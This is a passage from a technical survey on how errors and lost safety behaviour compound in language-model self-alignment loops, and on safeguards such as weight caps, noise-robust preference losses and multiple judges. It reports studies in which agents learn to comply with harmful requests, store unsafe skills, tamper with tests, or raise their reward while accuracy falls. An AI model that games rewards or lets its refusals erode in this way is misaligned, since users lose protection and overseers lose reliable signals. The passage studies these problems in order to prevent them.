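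The researchers tested the agents from each round with harmful requests designed to get past their safety training. In the reinforcement learning system, the average harmfulness of the replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Accuracy also fell on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on topics where models often repeat common falsehoods. In the memory system, resistance to the harmful requests declined more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster.

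A starting score of 3.6 means that harmful replies to these prompts were already common, so the experiment does not show a rare output becoming more common. It also does not isolate the effect of lacking outside correction, because the researchers did not run the same systems with outside correction for comparison.

Wang and colleagues argue that the decline is inevitable in a closed system. Each round trains on a finite sample of outputs, which often lacks safe behaviors that the model rarely shows, and nothing in that round then maintains them. But the proof also assumes that a behavior loses part of its probability, on average, whenever the sample contains neither it nor anything similar. The decline is therefore largely built into the assumptions. Under exact copying, gains in some runs balance losses in others. The same assumption implies that rare harmful outputs fade, because they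 are also often missing from the sample.

Their other theoretical result is that a closed system cannot gain information about an outside standard of safety. That information could still stay constant, so the result doesn't prove that safety must fall. But it plausibly explains why refusals might weaken in a loop that never requires them.

The lack of a training signal may not fully explain the results. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes runs in which a simulated user responded positively to whatever the model produced. The runs began with only refusals, so the user was encouraging refusals, yet the process could still remove the model's safety training. Encouragement within a conversation may not work like a reward in training, but the result suggests that refusals in a loop do not necessarily last.

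### Measurements that would tell the two apart

Comparing safety scores from before and after training cannot show whether harmful behavior increased because training selected for it or because an existing safeguard faded. The two explanations predict different patterns in the training data and across repeated runs.

| Measurement | If the loop selects a harmful output | If a safeguard fades |
|---|---|---|
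| Harmful outputs in the loop | The judge accepts them more often than good ones | There may be none |
| A repeat run without those outputs | Harm stops rising | Harm still rises |
| Types of harmful reply | The favored type spreads first | Many types become more common together |

Khalifa and colleagues retrained a model without the examples of test tampering, and the result suggested that the tampering had grown from those examples. The closest comparable evidence on the loss of refusals is Shao and colleagues' finding that safety fell even without any explicitly harmful data.

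A further run could test whether refusals decline as a side effect of training or because the model learns to answer everything. It would use the same tasks and number of steps but replace the judge's verdicts with random ones. If refusals fell just as much, the training updates alone would be enough to weaken them, whereas if refusals held steady, the rewards for attempting an answer would be the likelier cause. Random verdicts can change how far a model moves in training, so researchers would need to compare the runs at similar distances from the starting model.

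Evaluators would also need many samples per prompt. In several of their tests, Shao and colleagues recorded only the model's most likely reply. Such a test would show a complete change from safe to harmful if the probability of one harmful reply rose from 40% to 60% while refusal fell from 60% to 40%, but no change if the harmful reply rose from 0.1% to 10%. Angell and colleagues sampled finished models repeatedly. Doing the same after each round would show whether a harmful reply was becoming more likely on prompts where it had been rare. None of these studies of declining safety reports such measurements.

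### Agents that store harmful habits

Some agents improve without any change to their weights, by saving notes or procedures and consulting them later. An error can then spread to later tasks through memory. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent over 100 rounds and found that its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly deteriorated. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from this one case it concluded that refunds earn good ratings.

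*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save procedures as reusable "skills." The researchers gave the agents a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks, erased everything except the saved skills, and then set three new harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them during the new tasks, and 15 caused harm during those tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so most of the harm came from the malicious experience. In the two combinations they examined more closely, the rate was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. Most of the increase came from the first three malicious tasks. There was no sign of the steady multiplication that a fixed selection ratio would produce.

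Memories of harmless work can weaken refusals too. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents collect experience only from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful ones. An agent based on GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful web tasks before it had any memories and 51% afterwards. When extra instructions of the same length replaced the memories, it carried out 38%, so the increase came from the content of the memories and not from the longer prompt. In most of the cases examined, the memories had encouraged the agent to carry out tasks. In some others, they had only helped it format its output correctly, so it completed a harmful task that it would otherwise have failed.

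Harmless experience looks safe in Mao and colleagues' study but risky in Zhao and colleagues' because the studies tested agents on different kinds of requests. Mao and colleagues used harmless requests, on which an agent does damage mainly if it has stored an unsafe procedure. Zhao and colleagues used harmful requests, where safety depends on the agent's willingness to refuse.

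## Safeguards that limit the weight of suspect examples

To limit the weight that mislabeled examples can get, some boosting algorithms cap every example's weight, and others stop training on examples that the classifiers keep misclassifying. Methods for training language models now include close counterparts of both, though nearly all the tests use labels that experimenters flipped at random.

### Capping the weight of each example

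In *MadaBoost*, Domingo and Watanabe changed one rule of AdaBoost so that an example's weight can fall below its starting value but not rise above it. A mislabeled example then gains influence only when other examples lose weight.

Servedio (2003) turned this idea into an exact limit in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*. The SmoothBoost algorithm has a setting κ, the share of training examples that the final vote may get wrong. It also uses γ, the base learner's advantage over guessing, which is 0.2 if the weighted error is 0.3.

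1. Every example starts with a raw weight of 1 and a score of 0.
2. The base learner trains a classifier, counting each example by its share of the total raw weight.
3. An example's score rises by 1 − θ if the classifier gets it right and falls by 1 + θ if not, where θ is a small target margin.
4. The example's raw weight becomes 1 if its score is below 0, and (1 − γ)^(score/2) otherwise.
5. Training stops once the average raw weight falls below κ.

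While training continues, the raw weights of m examples add up to at least κm, so no example holds more than 1/(κm) of the total. If a fraction η of the examples have wrong labels, together they hold at most η/κ of the weight. In Servedio's illustration, 1% of the examples are wrong and the base learner can tolerate wrong examples holding 10% of the weight. A booster that raised some weights to 20 times the average could give the wrong examples 20%, and the learner might fail. Setting κ to 10% limits their share to 10%. This limit holds even if an adversary chose the errors.

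The cap limits the accuracy that can be guaranteed. When training stops, every example that the vote gets wrong still has a raw weight of 1, which guarantees only that fewer than a fraction κ of the examples are wrong. A smaller κ loosens the cap and lengthens training. The table applies the theorems for SmoothBoost and AdaBoost to the earlier spam filter, with one wrong label among 1,000 and a weighted error of 0.3 in every round.

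| κ | Most weight the wrong label can hold | Rounds that suffice, SmoothBoost | Rounds that suffice, AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 559 | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 5,590 | 58 |
| 0.1% | no limit | 55,902 | 87 |

At a κ of 10%, the wrong label can hold at most 1% of the weight, whereas under AdaBoost it reached 46% in 12 rounds. But the final vote could then misclassify up to 99 emails, including every example of some rare but real kind of spam. Servedio proves that this trade-off is nearly unavoidable, because a booster with the same error guarantee and a cap 64 times lower would let a learner tolerate more adversarial noise than an earlier theorem allows.

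A cap on example weights also does not remove the failure that Long and Servedio later identified. Freund points out that MadaBoost minimizes a convex potential, so their theorem applies to it. However, Domingo and Watanabe proved that MadaBoost can tolerate random noise by showing that it can work from averages over the data alone. A learner can correct those averages for random label flips instead of training directly on the noisy labels.

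### Fewer choices per selection

When a judge picks one of K answers, the share of any kind of answer can grow at most K-fold in a round. SmoothBoost with κ = 1/K similarly holds errors to K times their share of the data, but its limit is based on the original share for the whole run. The limit on selection is based on the previous round's output, so the allowed growth compounds from round to round. The table shows this for an error that starts at 0.1% of outputs and that the judge picks whenever it appears.

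| Choices per selection | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 6.2% | 64% |
| 8 | 40% | nearly 100% |

Offering fewer choices slows the growth of good answers and errors by the same factor. Two rounds with two choices have exactly the same effect as one round with four, so a developer who adds rounds to make up for the slower progress gives the error the same opportunity to grow. Offering fewer choices still helps if the number of rounds is fixed, or if someone inspects the model between rounds. It also makes reference data more effective, because the earlier bound on an error's growth holds up to a synthetic share of 50% with two choices, compared with 25% with four.

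However, diluting bad data with good data does not always protect a model. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data (data that gives a model a hidden unwanted behavior).

### Giving up on examples missed too often

Freund's boost-by-majority algorithm eventually lowers the weight of an example that the classifiers keep getting wrong. It fixes the number of rounds in advance and gives every classifier one vote. An example's potential is the chance that the final vote will get it wrong, assuming that each remaining classifier gets it right with probability ½ + γ. Its weight is the chance that the next vote will decide the outcome.

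Suppose 11 of 21 rounds are over and each remaining classifier has a 70% chance of being right. The table compares the weights with AdaBoost's at a constant error of 0.3. Both columns are scaled so that an example with eight correct votes has a weight of 1.

| Right votes so far, out of 11 | Weight, boost-by-majority | Weight, AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 19 | 5 |
| 4 | 69 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 161 |
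| 1 | 10 | 377 |
| 0 | 0 | 879 |

If the first 11 of 21 classifiers all get an example wrong, the final majority vote will too, so boost-by-majority gives the example zero weight, whereas AdaBoost gives it the most. Boost-by-majority's potential function levels off for such examples, so it is not convex, and Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to the algorithm.

BrownBoost, a later version, gives more accurate classifiers a larger vote, as AdaBoost does. The developer sets a target error ε, the share of examples the booster may misclassify, instead of a number of rounds. BrownBoost becomes AdaBoost when ε is zero. RobustBoost adds a target margin θ and gives an example with margin m the weight exp(−(m − μ)²/(2σ²)), a bell curve whose center μ and width σ change during training. In Freund's experiments, the width shrinks from about 2.5 to 0.1 and the center ends at θ, so nearly all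 the final weight is on examples with margins close to θ.

These boosters largely solve the 21-feature test problem that defeats AdaBoost. Cheamanunkul and colleagues measured error on new examples, judged by their true labels, at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. AdaBoost misclassified 23% to 24% at these rates, while BrownBoost misclassified 0%, 3% and 9%, and RobustBoost 1%, 5% and 12%. The non-convex boosters did better because, as their margins show, they had stopped trying to fit the mislabeled large-margin examples after about 100 rounds, so those examples no longer pulled the vote away from the right answer. On a second synthetic problem with 10% noise, in which no combination of the base classifiers is exactly right, Freund found an error of 4.3% for RobustBoost, 7.1% for LogitBoost and 11.5% for AdaBoost.

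The target error, ε, must be set carefully. When Cheamanunkul and colleagues set it two percentage points below a true noise rate of 10%, BrownBoost and RobustBoost both stalled and misclassified 40% of the training examples by their true labels, more than AdaBoost did. With ε two points above the noise rate, BrownBoost misclassified 14% and RobustBoost 0%. Developers rarely know the noise rate, so the researchers also devised a version that starts with ε at zero and raises it slightly whenever training stalls. The lowest rate of added noise in either paper was 10%, so these results provide little evidence about errors that affect one example in 1,000.

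### Setting aside prompts that never pass

A self-alignment loop can stop training on whole prompts in the same way. GRPO already does this to some extent, because it learns nothing from a group in which the judge rejects every answer. A loop that concentrates on unsolved prompts, such as the one Amin and colleagues designed, needs an explicit rule for when to stop.

In the earlier example with a faulty check, ten of 1,000 prompts could never pass. Dropping every unsolved prompt after ten rounds would remove these ten and 106 good ones. Waiting until after 20 rounds would remove the same ten and only 11 good ones, but by then the loop would have done most of the work the rule was meant to save.

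Those figures assume that all the good prompts are equally hard. If the outside labeler solved 50 of them only 2% of the time, 33 of those would still be unsolved after 20 rounds, more than three times the number of faulty prompts. The rule also misses prompts for which the check occasionally accepts a wrong answer, since those prompts sometimes pass. A stricter rule, such as dropping prompts with a pass rate below 10%, would catch many of these but also drop prompts that the model is just beginning to solve.

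### Soft margins and early stopping

A booster designed to give every training example a large margin must also fit the mislabeled ones, so a single wrong label can determine the result. A soft margin lets some examples fall short of the target for a limited penalty. If the penalty grows in proportion to the shortfall, every example that falls short has the same weight, so weight is capped. If the penalty levels off, as in RobustBoost, the weight of the examples that fall furthest short drops back toward zero.

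The theory behind this bounds the error on new data by the share of training examples with a margin below θ, plus a term that shrinks as θ grows. Misclassifying a few training examples can therefore help if it lets the classifier label the rest with more confidence. On the 21-feature problem with 10% noise, raising RobustBoost's target margin from 0 to 0.2 lowered its error from 5.5% to 0.9%.

Early stopping ends training before the model has fitted the wrong labels. Long and Servedio proved that it does not solve boosting's problem with label noise, but it can help preference training, since the DPO models that Liang and colleagues trained on flipped labels usually got worse after the first pass. Their noise-tolerant method, ROPO, kept improving. With 20% of labels flipped, its win rate with Llama-2-7B rose from 58.4% after one pass to 78.0% after three. Stopping early would have discarded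 most of that gain, so the benefits of the two methods do not simply add.

Stopping a self-alignment loop early limits how many times selection can amplify an error, but it is hard to know when to stop. In the majority-vote experiments, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the decline did not show in the loop's own score.

### Preference losses that allow for flipped labels

Several newer losses change how DPO weights pairs whose labels conflict with the model's ranking. In the formulas, m is a pair's margin, σ is the same function as in DPO's loss, and η is the label-flip rate.

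A symmetric loss ℓ is one for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is always the same constant C. If a fraction η of labels flip at random, the average loss on a pair is

(1 − η)ℓ(m) + ηℓ(−m) = (1 − 2η)ℓ(m) + ηC.

The noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the same model minimizes the loss with or without noise as long as η is below one half. Nishimori and colleagues use this property for preference training. One of their losses is the sigmoid loss σ(−m), which gives a pair with margin m the weight σ(m)σ(−m). This weight is largest at m = 0 and falls equally on both sides, so the loss gives little weight to strongly contradicted pairs, much as RobustBoost does.

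Liang and colleagues' ROPO combines the sigmoid loss with DPO's. Its weight is

4α/(1 + α)² × σ(−m) × (1 + ασ(m)),

where α, usually 14, sets the share of the sigmoid loss. ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest losses and generates new answers to their prompts.

The rDPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues corrects for a known flip rate instead. With L(m) for DPO's loss, it is

[(1 − η)L(m) − ηL(−m)]/(1 − 2η).

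The table shows how each loss weights a correctly labeled pair at a margin of +3 and a flipped pair at −3.

| Loss | Clean pair | Flipped pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |
| rDPO, η = 10% | 0.17 | 1.08 | 6.2 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 2.3 |
| Sigmoid | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

rDPO pushes harder than DPO on the flipped pair, but makes up for this by also pushing harder on clean pairs. If 10% of such pairs are flipped, the average push is 0.9 × 0.172 − 0.1 × 1.078 = 0.047, the same as DPO would apply if every label were right. The correction therefore works only on average, over many similar pairs with random flips. The correction also makes the result less certain, since Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η), which is 1.25 at 10% noise and 5 at 40%.

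In practice, losses that reduce the weight of contradicted pairs have done better than rDPO. Nishimori and colleagues trained a small Llama model on pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of preferences about chatbot replies. With 40% of labels flipped, the model trained with the sigmoid loss beat the reference replies 60.7% of the time, compared with 58.4% for ROPO's loss, 55.5% for DPO and 55.2% for rDPO, even though rDPO received the true flip rate. Without flips, the win rates were 63.3%, 62.9%, 60.3% and 60.4%, respectively. Flipping the labels therefore lowered the win rate by 2.6 points for the sigmoid loss and 4.8 points for DPO.

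Liang and colleagues report much larger gains for the full ROPO method. On summaries of Reddit posts with 40% of labels flipped, Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 79.2% with ROPO and 35.2% with DPO. But ROPO also led by 22 points when the researchers flipped no labels. They attribute that lead to errors already in the data, although ROPO also trains on extra pairs that DPO doesn't use. The researchers also tested ROPO's parts separately, using Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped. The sigmoid loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding the extra pairs lowered it to 87.7%.

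### Giving each pair a reliability

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate how reliable each label is while the model trains. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1. If a = tanh(m/2) measures how far the model agrees with the label, the probability of seeing that label is

½ + (w − ½)a.

At w = 1 the pair counts as in DPO, at ½ it has no effect, and at 0 training treats the label as reversed. A penalty for distrusting labels keeps w at exactly 1 for every pair that the model agrees with or contradicts only mildly. The method measures margins in units of their typical spread, and on the first update it changes w only if the margin is below −c. The reliability then becomes

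w = λ(1 + |a|)/(2|a|(1 + λ)), where λ = exp(c) − 1.

With c at 0.85, the value for their language model, a margin of −2 gives a w of 0.66. Since 0.5 means no effect, the pair keeps at most a third of its normal effect. *PORT* reweights individual tokens, so one suspect phrase need not lower the weight of a whole answer.

Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and compared its replies with those of a baseline model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. The comparison included cDPO, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, and PLC-DPO, which blends each pair with its reverse according to the pair's margin. A score of 50 means the replies were as good as the baseline's.

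| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The two best methods, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, did no worse as the noise increased, but probably not because they identified the flipped labels. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the clean ones. PLC-DPO did just as well, even though its corrections were spread as if it chose pairs at random: when 20% of pairs were flipped, they received 20% of the correction. Both methods also beat DPO on the original labels. Much of the benefit may therefore come from fitting contradicted labels less closely in general, whether or not they are wrong.

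Detection would be far less useful for rare errors. If one label in 1,000 were wrong and RW-DPO flagged mislabeled and clean pairs at the same rates as in this experiment, only about one in 400 flagged pairs would be mislabeled.

### Hard examples that look mislabeled

Every method that discounts examples the model contradicts treats the contradiction as a sign of a wrong label. But the model may instead contradict a correct label because it has not yet learned something difficult. Luo and colleagues prove that for many pairs, no method can distinguish these cases from a single label.

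The proof makes detecting flipped labels as easy as possible by assuming that the true strength of each preference is known. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the lowest achievable error rate is 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), where d is the log odds that a person would prefer the better answer. This equals the share of people who would honestly choose the worse answer. If 60% prefer the better answer, even an ideal detector is wrong 40% of the time. Classifying 20,000 pairs without error would require a d of about 10, which means that only about one person in 20,000 would disagree with the majority.

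When flips are rare, a contradicted label is even weaker evidence of a flip. Suppose 90% of people would prefer one answer, and the label favors the other. If 1% of labels are flipped, the chance that this one is flipped is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. If 0.1% are flipped, the chance is below 1%, so the label is almost certainly the honest view of someone in the minority.

Rare safety examples are especially easy to mistake for errors. Suppose nearly all the pairs in a data set favor the more helpful answer, but two favor refusing a dangerous request that few users make. Training on the other pairs moves the model toward complying, which gives the two refusal pairs negative margins. A filter that removes the pairs with the most negative margins would discard the only examples of that refusal. The model's average test score would hardly change, because the test contains so few such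 requests.

Liang and colleagues recognize the problem and give the example of a prompt meant to reduce job discrimination, which the filter might discard because its label is wrong. To address this, ROPO has the model write new answers to each discarded prompt, pairs each one with the original answers, labels the original as better, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. This retains the prompt, but the model may not learn what the prompt was meant to teach, since the pair with the lowest loss is the one the model already agrees with most. Either original answer can also be the one labeled better, so the kept pair could favor the harmful one.

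Symmetric losses have a related drawback. Liang and colleagues prove that the best-fitting model under the sigmoid loss always predicts the majority's choice with certainty, even if the majority is only 60%. Under DPO's loss, it would predict that choice with 60% probability. Liang and colleagues keep some of DPO's loss in ROPO partly because its less certain predictions might avoid discriminating against minorities.

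### Errors that the judge approves

Like small-loss selection, most of these safeguards miss an error that the judge repeatedly approves, because the model learns the error too. RW-DPO, for example, leaves the reliability of a preference pair with such an error at exactly 1.

A noise-tolerant loss can even make such an error worse. In the earlier example of a judge that favored confident answers, 70% of the labels on certain pairs were wrong. A DPO model would predict the wrong order for those pairs with 70% probability, but the best fit under the sigmoid loss predicts it with certainty, because the loss treats the 30% of correct labels as noise. The guarantee for symmetric losses does not cover this case, because most labels on these pairs are wrong.

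In Luo and colleagues' simulations, the benefit of RW-DPO depended heavily on which labels were flipped. They measured the angle between a simple model's learned preferences and the true ones. When 5% to 10% of labels were wrong, all on pairs with an obvious better answer, RW-DPO closed about 80% of the gap between DPO and a model trained on the correct labels. It closed about 6% when 10% to 40% were wrong and the flips depended on an irrelevant feature of the answers. Their guarantee also requires the initial DPO model to point in roughly the right direction, and they note that even a minority of flips can prevent this if the flips depend on the content.

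SmoothBoost's cap is the exception, since it holds for any kind of error, including one an adversary designed. But it limits the total weight of wrong examples to a multiple of their share of the data. That share stays fixed in boosting, while in a self-alignment loop the judge's choices in one round determine the share in the next. If selection raises an error from 0.1% to 1.6% of the training data in two rounds, a cap with κ at 10% allows it up to 1% of the weight at first and up to 16% two rounds later.

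## Safeguards that bring in independent evidence

Limits on weight can't correct an error that the judge keeps approving. Correction has to come from a source that doesn't make the same mistake, such as a different judge, a person or a test with a known answer.

### What voting can remove

Bagging trains each classifier on a random resample of the data, regardless of which examples earlier classifiers missed, so one wrong label among 1,000 always makes up 0.1% of a resample on average. Because the resamples differ, the classifiers make some different mistakes, which tend to cancel in the vote. This is a plausible reason why bagging performed better than AdaBoost when Dietterich flipped labels at random. Voting does not cancel systematic noise. For example, if a clerk files every newsletter as spam, that pattern appears in every resample and every classifier learns it.

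The same arithmetic applies to judges. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, a majority accepts a wrong answer 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. If the judges are identical, they always vote together, so the majority still accepts 10% of wrong answers.

Real judges fall between these cases. Suppose 5% of wrong answers fool all the judges, and each judge independently accepts 5.3% of the rest, so each accepts about 10% in total. A majority of three then accepts 5.8% of wrong answers, and a majority of nine accepts 5.0%. Adding more judges cannot lower the rate below 5%.

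The voting rule also changes how fast a shared error spreads. In the earlier example, one judge accepted 80% of good outputs and every invented reference. The table extends that example to three judges that all accept the invented references but otherwise err independently.

| Rule | Good outputs accepted | Ordinary errors accepted | Selection ratio of the shared error | Rounds from 1 in 1,000 to parity with good outputs |
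|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 10% | 1.25 | 31 |
| Majority of three | 90% | 2.8% | 1.12 | 63 |
| All three must accept | 51% | 0.1% | 1.95 | 10 |

A majority vote slows the shared error only because it rejects fewer good outputs. Requiring all three judges to agree nearly eliminates ordinary errors, but the shared error then spreads three times as fast as with a single judge.

### How often model judges err together

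*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the overlap for nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had answers from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct.

If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of ρ, then n judges provide about as much information as

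n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli found a ρ of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%, whereas a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when independence would have produced fewer than one such case.

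Some of these shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions, since a third of the pairs came from those on which people disagreed most. But the nine judges were also equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes on a test of choosing the better of two chatbot replies, which is closer to the judge's task in self-alignment. More sophisticated methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between these judges and independent ones, even when the methods could use the correct answers.

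Choosing judges from different companies offers limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they approved wrong answers that they would also have given.

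Voting requires one extra verdict per judge and mainly removes mistakes that differ between judges. Its effect over many rounds is less clear. Gupta and Joshi report that neither of the two judge-panel studies in their synthesis tested a panel during reinforcement learning.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed using votes to stop failures from building up over repeated training. His proposal is for systems that combine many decisions by a weak model into a better answer, then train a new model to produce such answers directly. If an answer combines ten decisions and any bad one spoils it, a failure rate of 1% becomes about 10%, and repeating the process a few times can make failure almost certain.

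The "reliability amplification" step lowers the failure rate again. Three copies of the model discuss a problem, and each proposes an action. The copies then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes.

If each of the three copies fails 1% of the time and failures are independent, two or more fail together only 0.03% of the time. Exactly one copy fails about 3% of the time, and the outcome then depends on whether the two sound copies can recognize the bad proposal. If they can't, the system picks one of the three proposals at random and the overall failure rate stays near 1%.

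If the sound copies always succeed, voting changes a failure rate of ε to about 3ε². A cycle that combines ten decisions and then votes gives 3(10ε)² = 300ε², which is lower than ε only if ε is below about 0.3%. A failure rate that starts at 0.1% falls to 0.03% after one cycle and 0.003% after two. A rate that starts at 1% rises to about 3% after one cycle.

The copies also have to fail independently on the same input. Separate samples from one model may do this when the error is rare among the model's answers to that prompt. But if the model answers a prompt with the same false date 90% of the time, the majority answer from three samples will be that date 97% of the time. Reliability amplification can therefore make an error more frequent if it occurs on few prompts but is the model's usual answer to those prompts.

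Each decision requires at least three model runs, plus the discussion. Christiano wrote code for the vote, but he supports it with a theoretical argument, without a test over repeated training.

### Comparing successive models

A self-rewarding loop without a second judge can still compare its model with earlier versions. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) treats disagreement between successive versions as a sign that preferences are unreliable. Each round has four steps.

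1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The current model and the previous one each rank the five answers. They score an answer by how much more likely it has become since the start of the loop.
3. The ten possible pairs of answers show how often the two rankings agree. The average agreement over all prompts is the consistency rate C.
4. DPO trains on each prompt's best and worst answers in the current ranking with weight C, and on the same pair in reverse order with weight 1 − C.

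Training pushes up a pair's margin m in proportion to C − σ(m), so the push falls to zero when the model predicts the preference with probability C. If C is 0.8, this happens at a margin of about 1.4.

The researchers ran this method and ordinary self-rewarding training with a Llama 3 model. The table gives the average score on five reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

| Rounds completed | Ordinary self-rewarding | CREAM |
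|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| 1 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| 5 | 68.6 | 82.7 |

CREAM's results are unusually good evidence that a safeguard can work over several rounds. The method prevented most of the decline, though improvement did not continue indefinitely. It also needs few extra resources, only the previous model and a second ranking of the answers.

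The method can't detect an error that both versions share. By the second round, the two rankings agreed on 92% of pairs, but the model ordered no more than 70% of test pairs correctly. If both figures applied to the same pairs, the two versions would be wrong together on at least 22% of them. Training a model on its predecessor's preferences makes the two agree, so high agreement may mean that the model has learned its predecessor's mistakes.

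The consistency rate is also a single number for the whole data set. If the two versions disagree about only one prompt, CREAM slightly discounts every preference instead of just the doubtful one.

Averaging the scores of three models trained with different learning rates gave a benchmark average of 81.3 after two rounds, compared with 80.7 for one model and 83.4 for CREAM. Models with the same origin and similar training probably share too many errors for averaging to help much.

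A related method compares two judgments by the same model. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, asked a model which of two answers was better, and also inferred its preference from how DPO had changed the answers' probabilities. The two judgments conflicted on about half of the pairs, the rate expected by chance. Training only on pairs where they agreed, with a penalty for disagreement, improved the model over three rounds. But the penalty makes the judgments more alike, so their agreement becomes weaker evidence of correctness.

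### Changing labels instead of weights

Standard boosting theory assumes that the base learner can do better than random guessing however the examples are weighted, which may be impossible when some labels are wrong. Agnostic boosting assumes that no perfect classifier exists and aims to do almost as well as the best rule in a chosen class. If that rule disagrees with 5% of the labels, the booster's error should be only slightly above 5%.

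In 2009, Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade showed that such a booster can change labels instead of weights. An example that would have had a weight of w, between 0 and 1, keeps its label with probability w and otherwise gets one of the two labels, chosen with equal probability. If w is 0.2, the example has its original label 60% of the time and the opposite one 40% of the time. The random labels cancel on average, so the example influences the next classifier one-fifth as much as an example at full weight.

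The guarantee covers any pattern of wrong labels, but it measures success against those same labels, and a coin toss adds no evidence about which of them are true. If a judge has marked every invented reference as good, the rule that best matches the labels also approves invented references.

Iterative label refinement adds evidence. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) start with a set of prompts and answers, some of them wrong, and correct the set.

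1. They split the data in half and train a separate model on each half.
2. Each model writes new answers to the prompts in the half it has not seen. A model trained on a wrong answer might simply repeat it.
3. A judge compares each new answer with the existing one.
4. The new answer replaces the old one if the judge prefers it. At most 15% of the answers change per round, and the judge's most confident choices take priority.
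5. A new model, starting from the original pretrained one, trains on the whole revised set.

Ye and colleagues tested label refinement on mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. Small models wrote the initial answers and served as judges for larger ones. Over several rounds, label refinement improved the larger models in all four test settings, while DPO with the same kind of unreliable judge brought little or no gain. The judge's comparisons were essential, since replacing 15% of the answers without using them made the model worse.

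They also recruited people to write answers to 1,000 prompts in one to two minutes each, and to compare answers in 30 to 60 seconds. Label refinement again did better than DPO, but this experiment lasted only two rounds.

The method works best on scattered mistakes that a model trained on other examples would not repeat. The two half-data models together need about as much training as one full model, so each round requires roughly twice as much training as an ordinary round, plus one comparison per prompt.

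A judge that favors an error can still spread it. Suppose 0.1% of the answers contain the error, the new answers contain it at the same rate, and the judge always prefers it. The error's share then nearly doubles each round, as it does when a judge picks one answer out of two. The 15% limit would not stop this, because the judge's confident mistakes would be among the first replacements.

### Outside checks on a few examples

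A small number of true answers can correct errors that all the available judges share, but the effect depends on which prompts those answers cover. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using the model's majority answer as the label unless they had obtained the true one. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

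| Problems with true answers | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, where the majority label misleads most | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, chosen by a classifier, with other doubtful problems dropped | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Random checks made almost no difference. Some of the budget went to problems where the majority was already right, and most of the wrong labels stayed in place.

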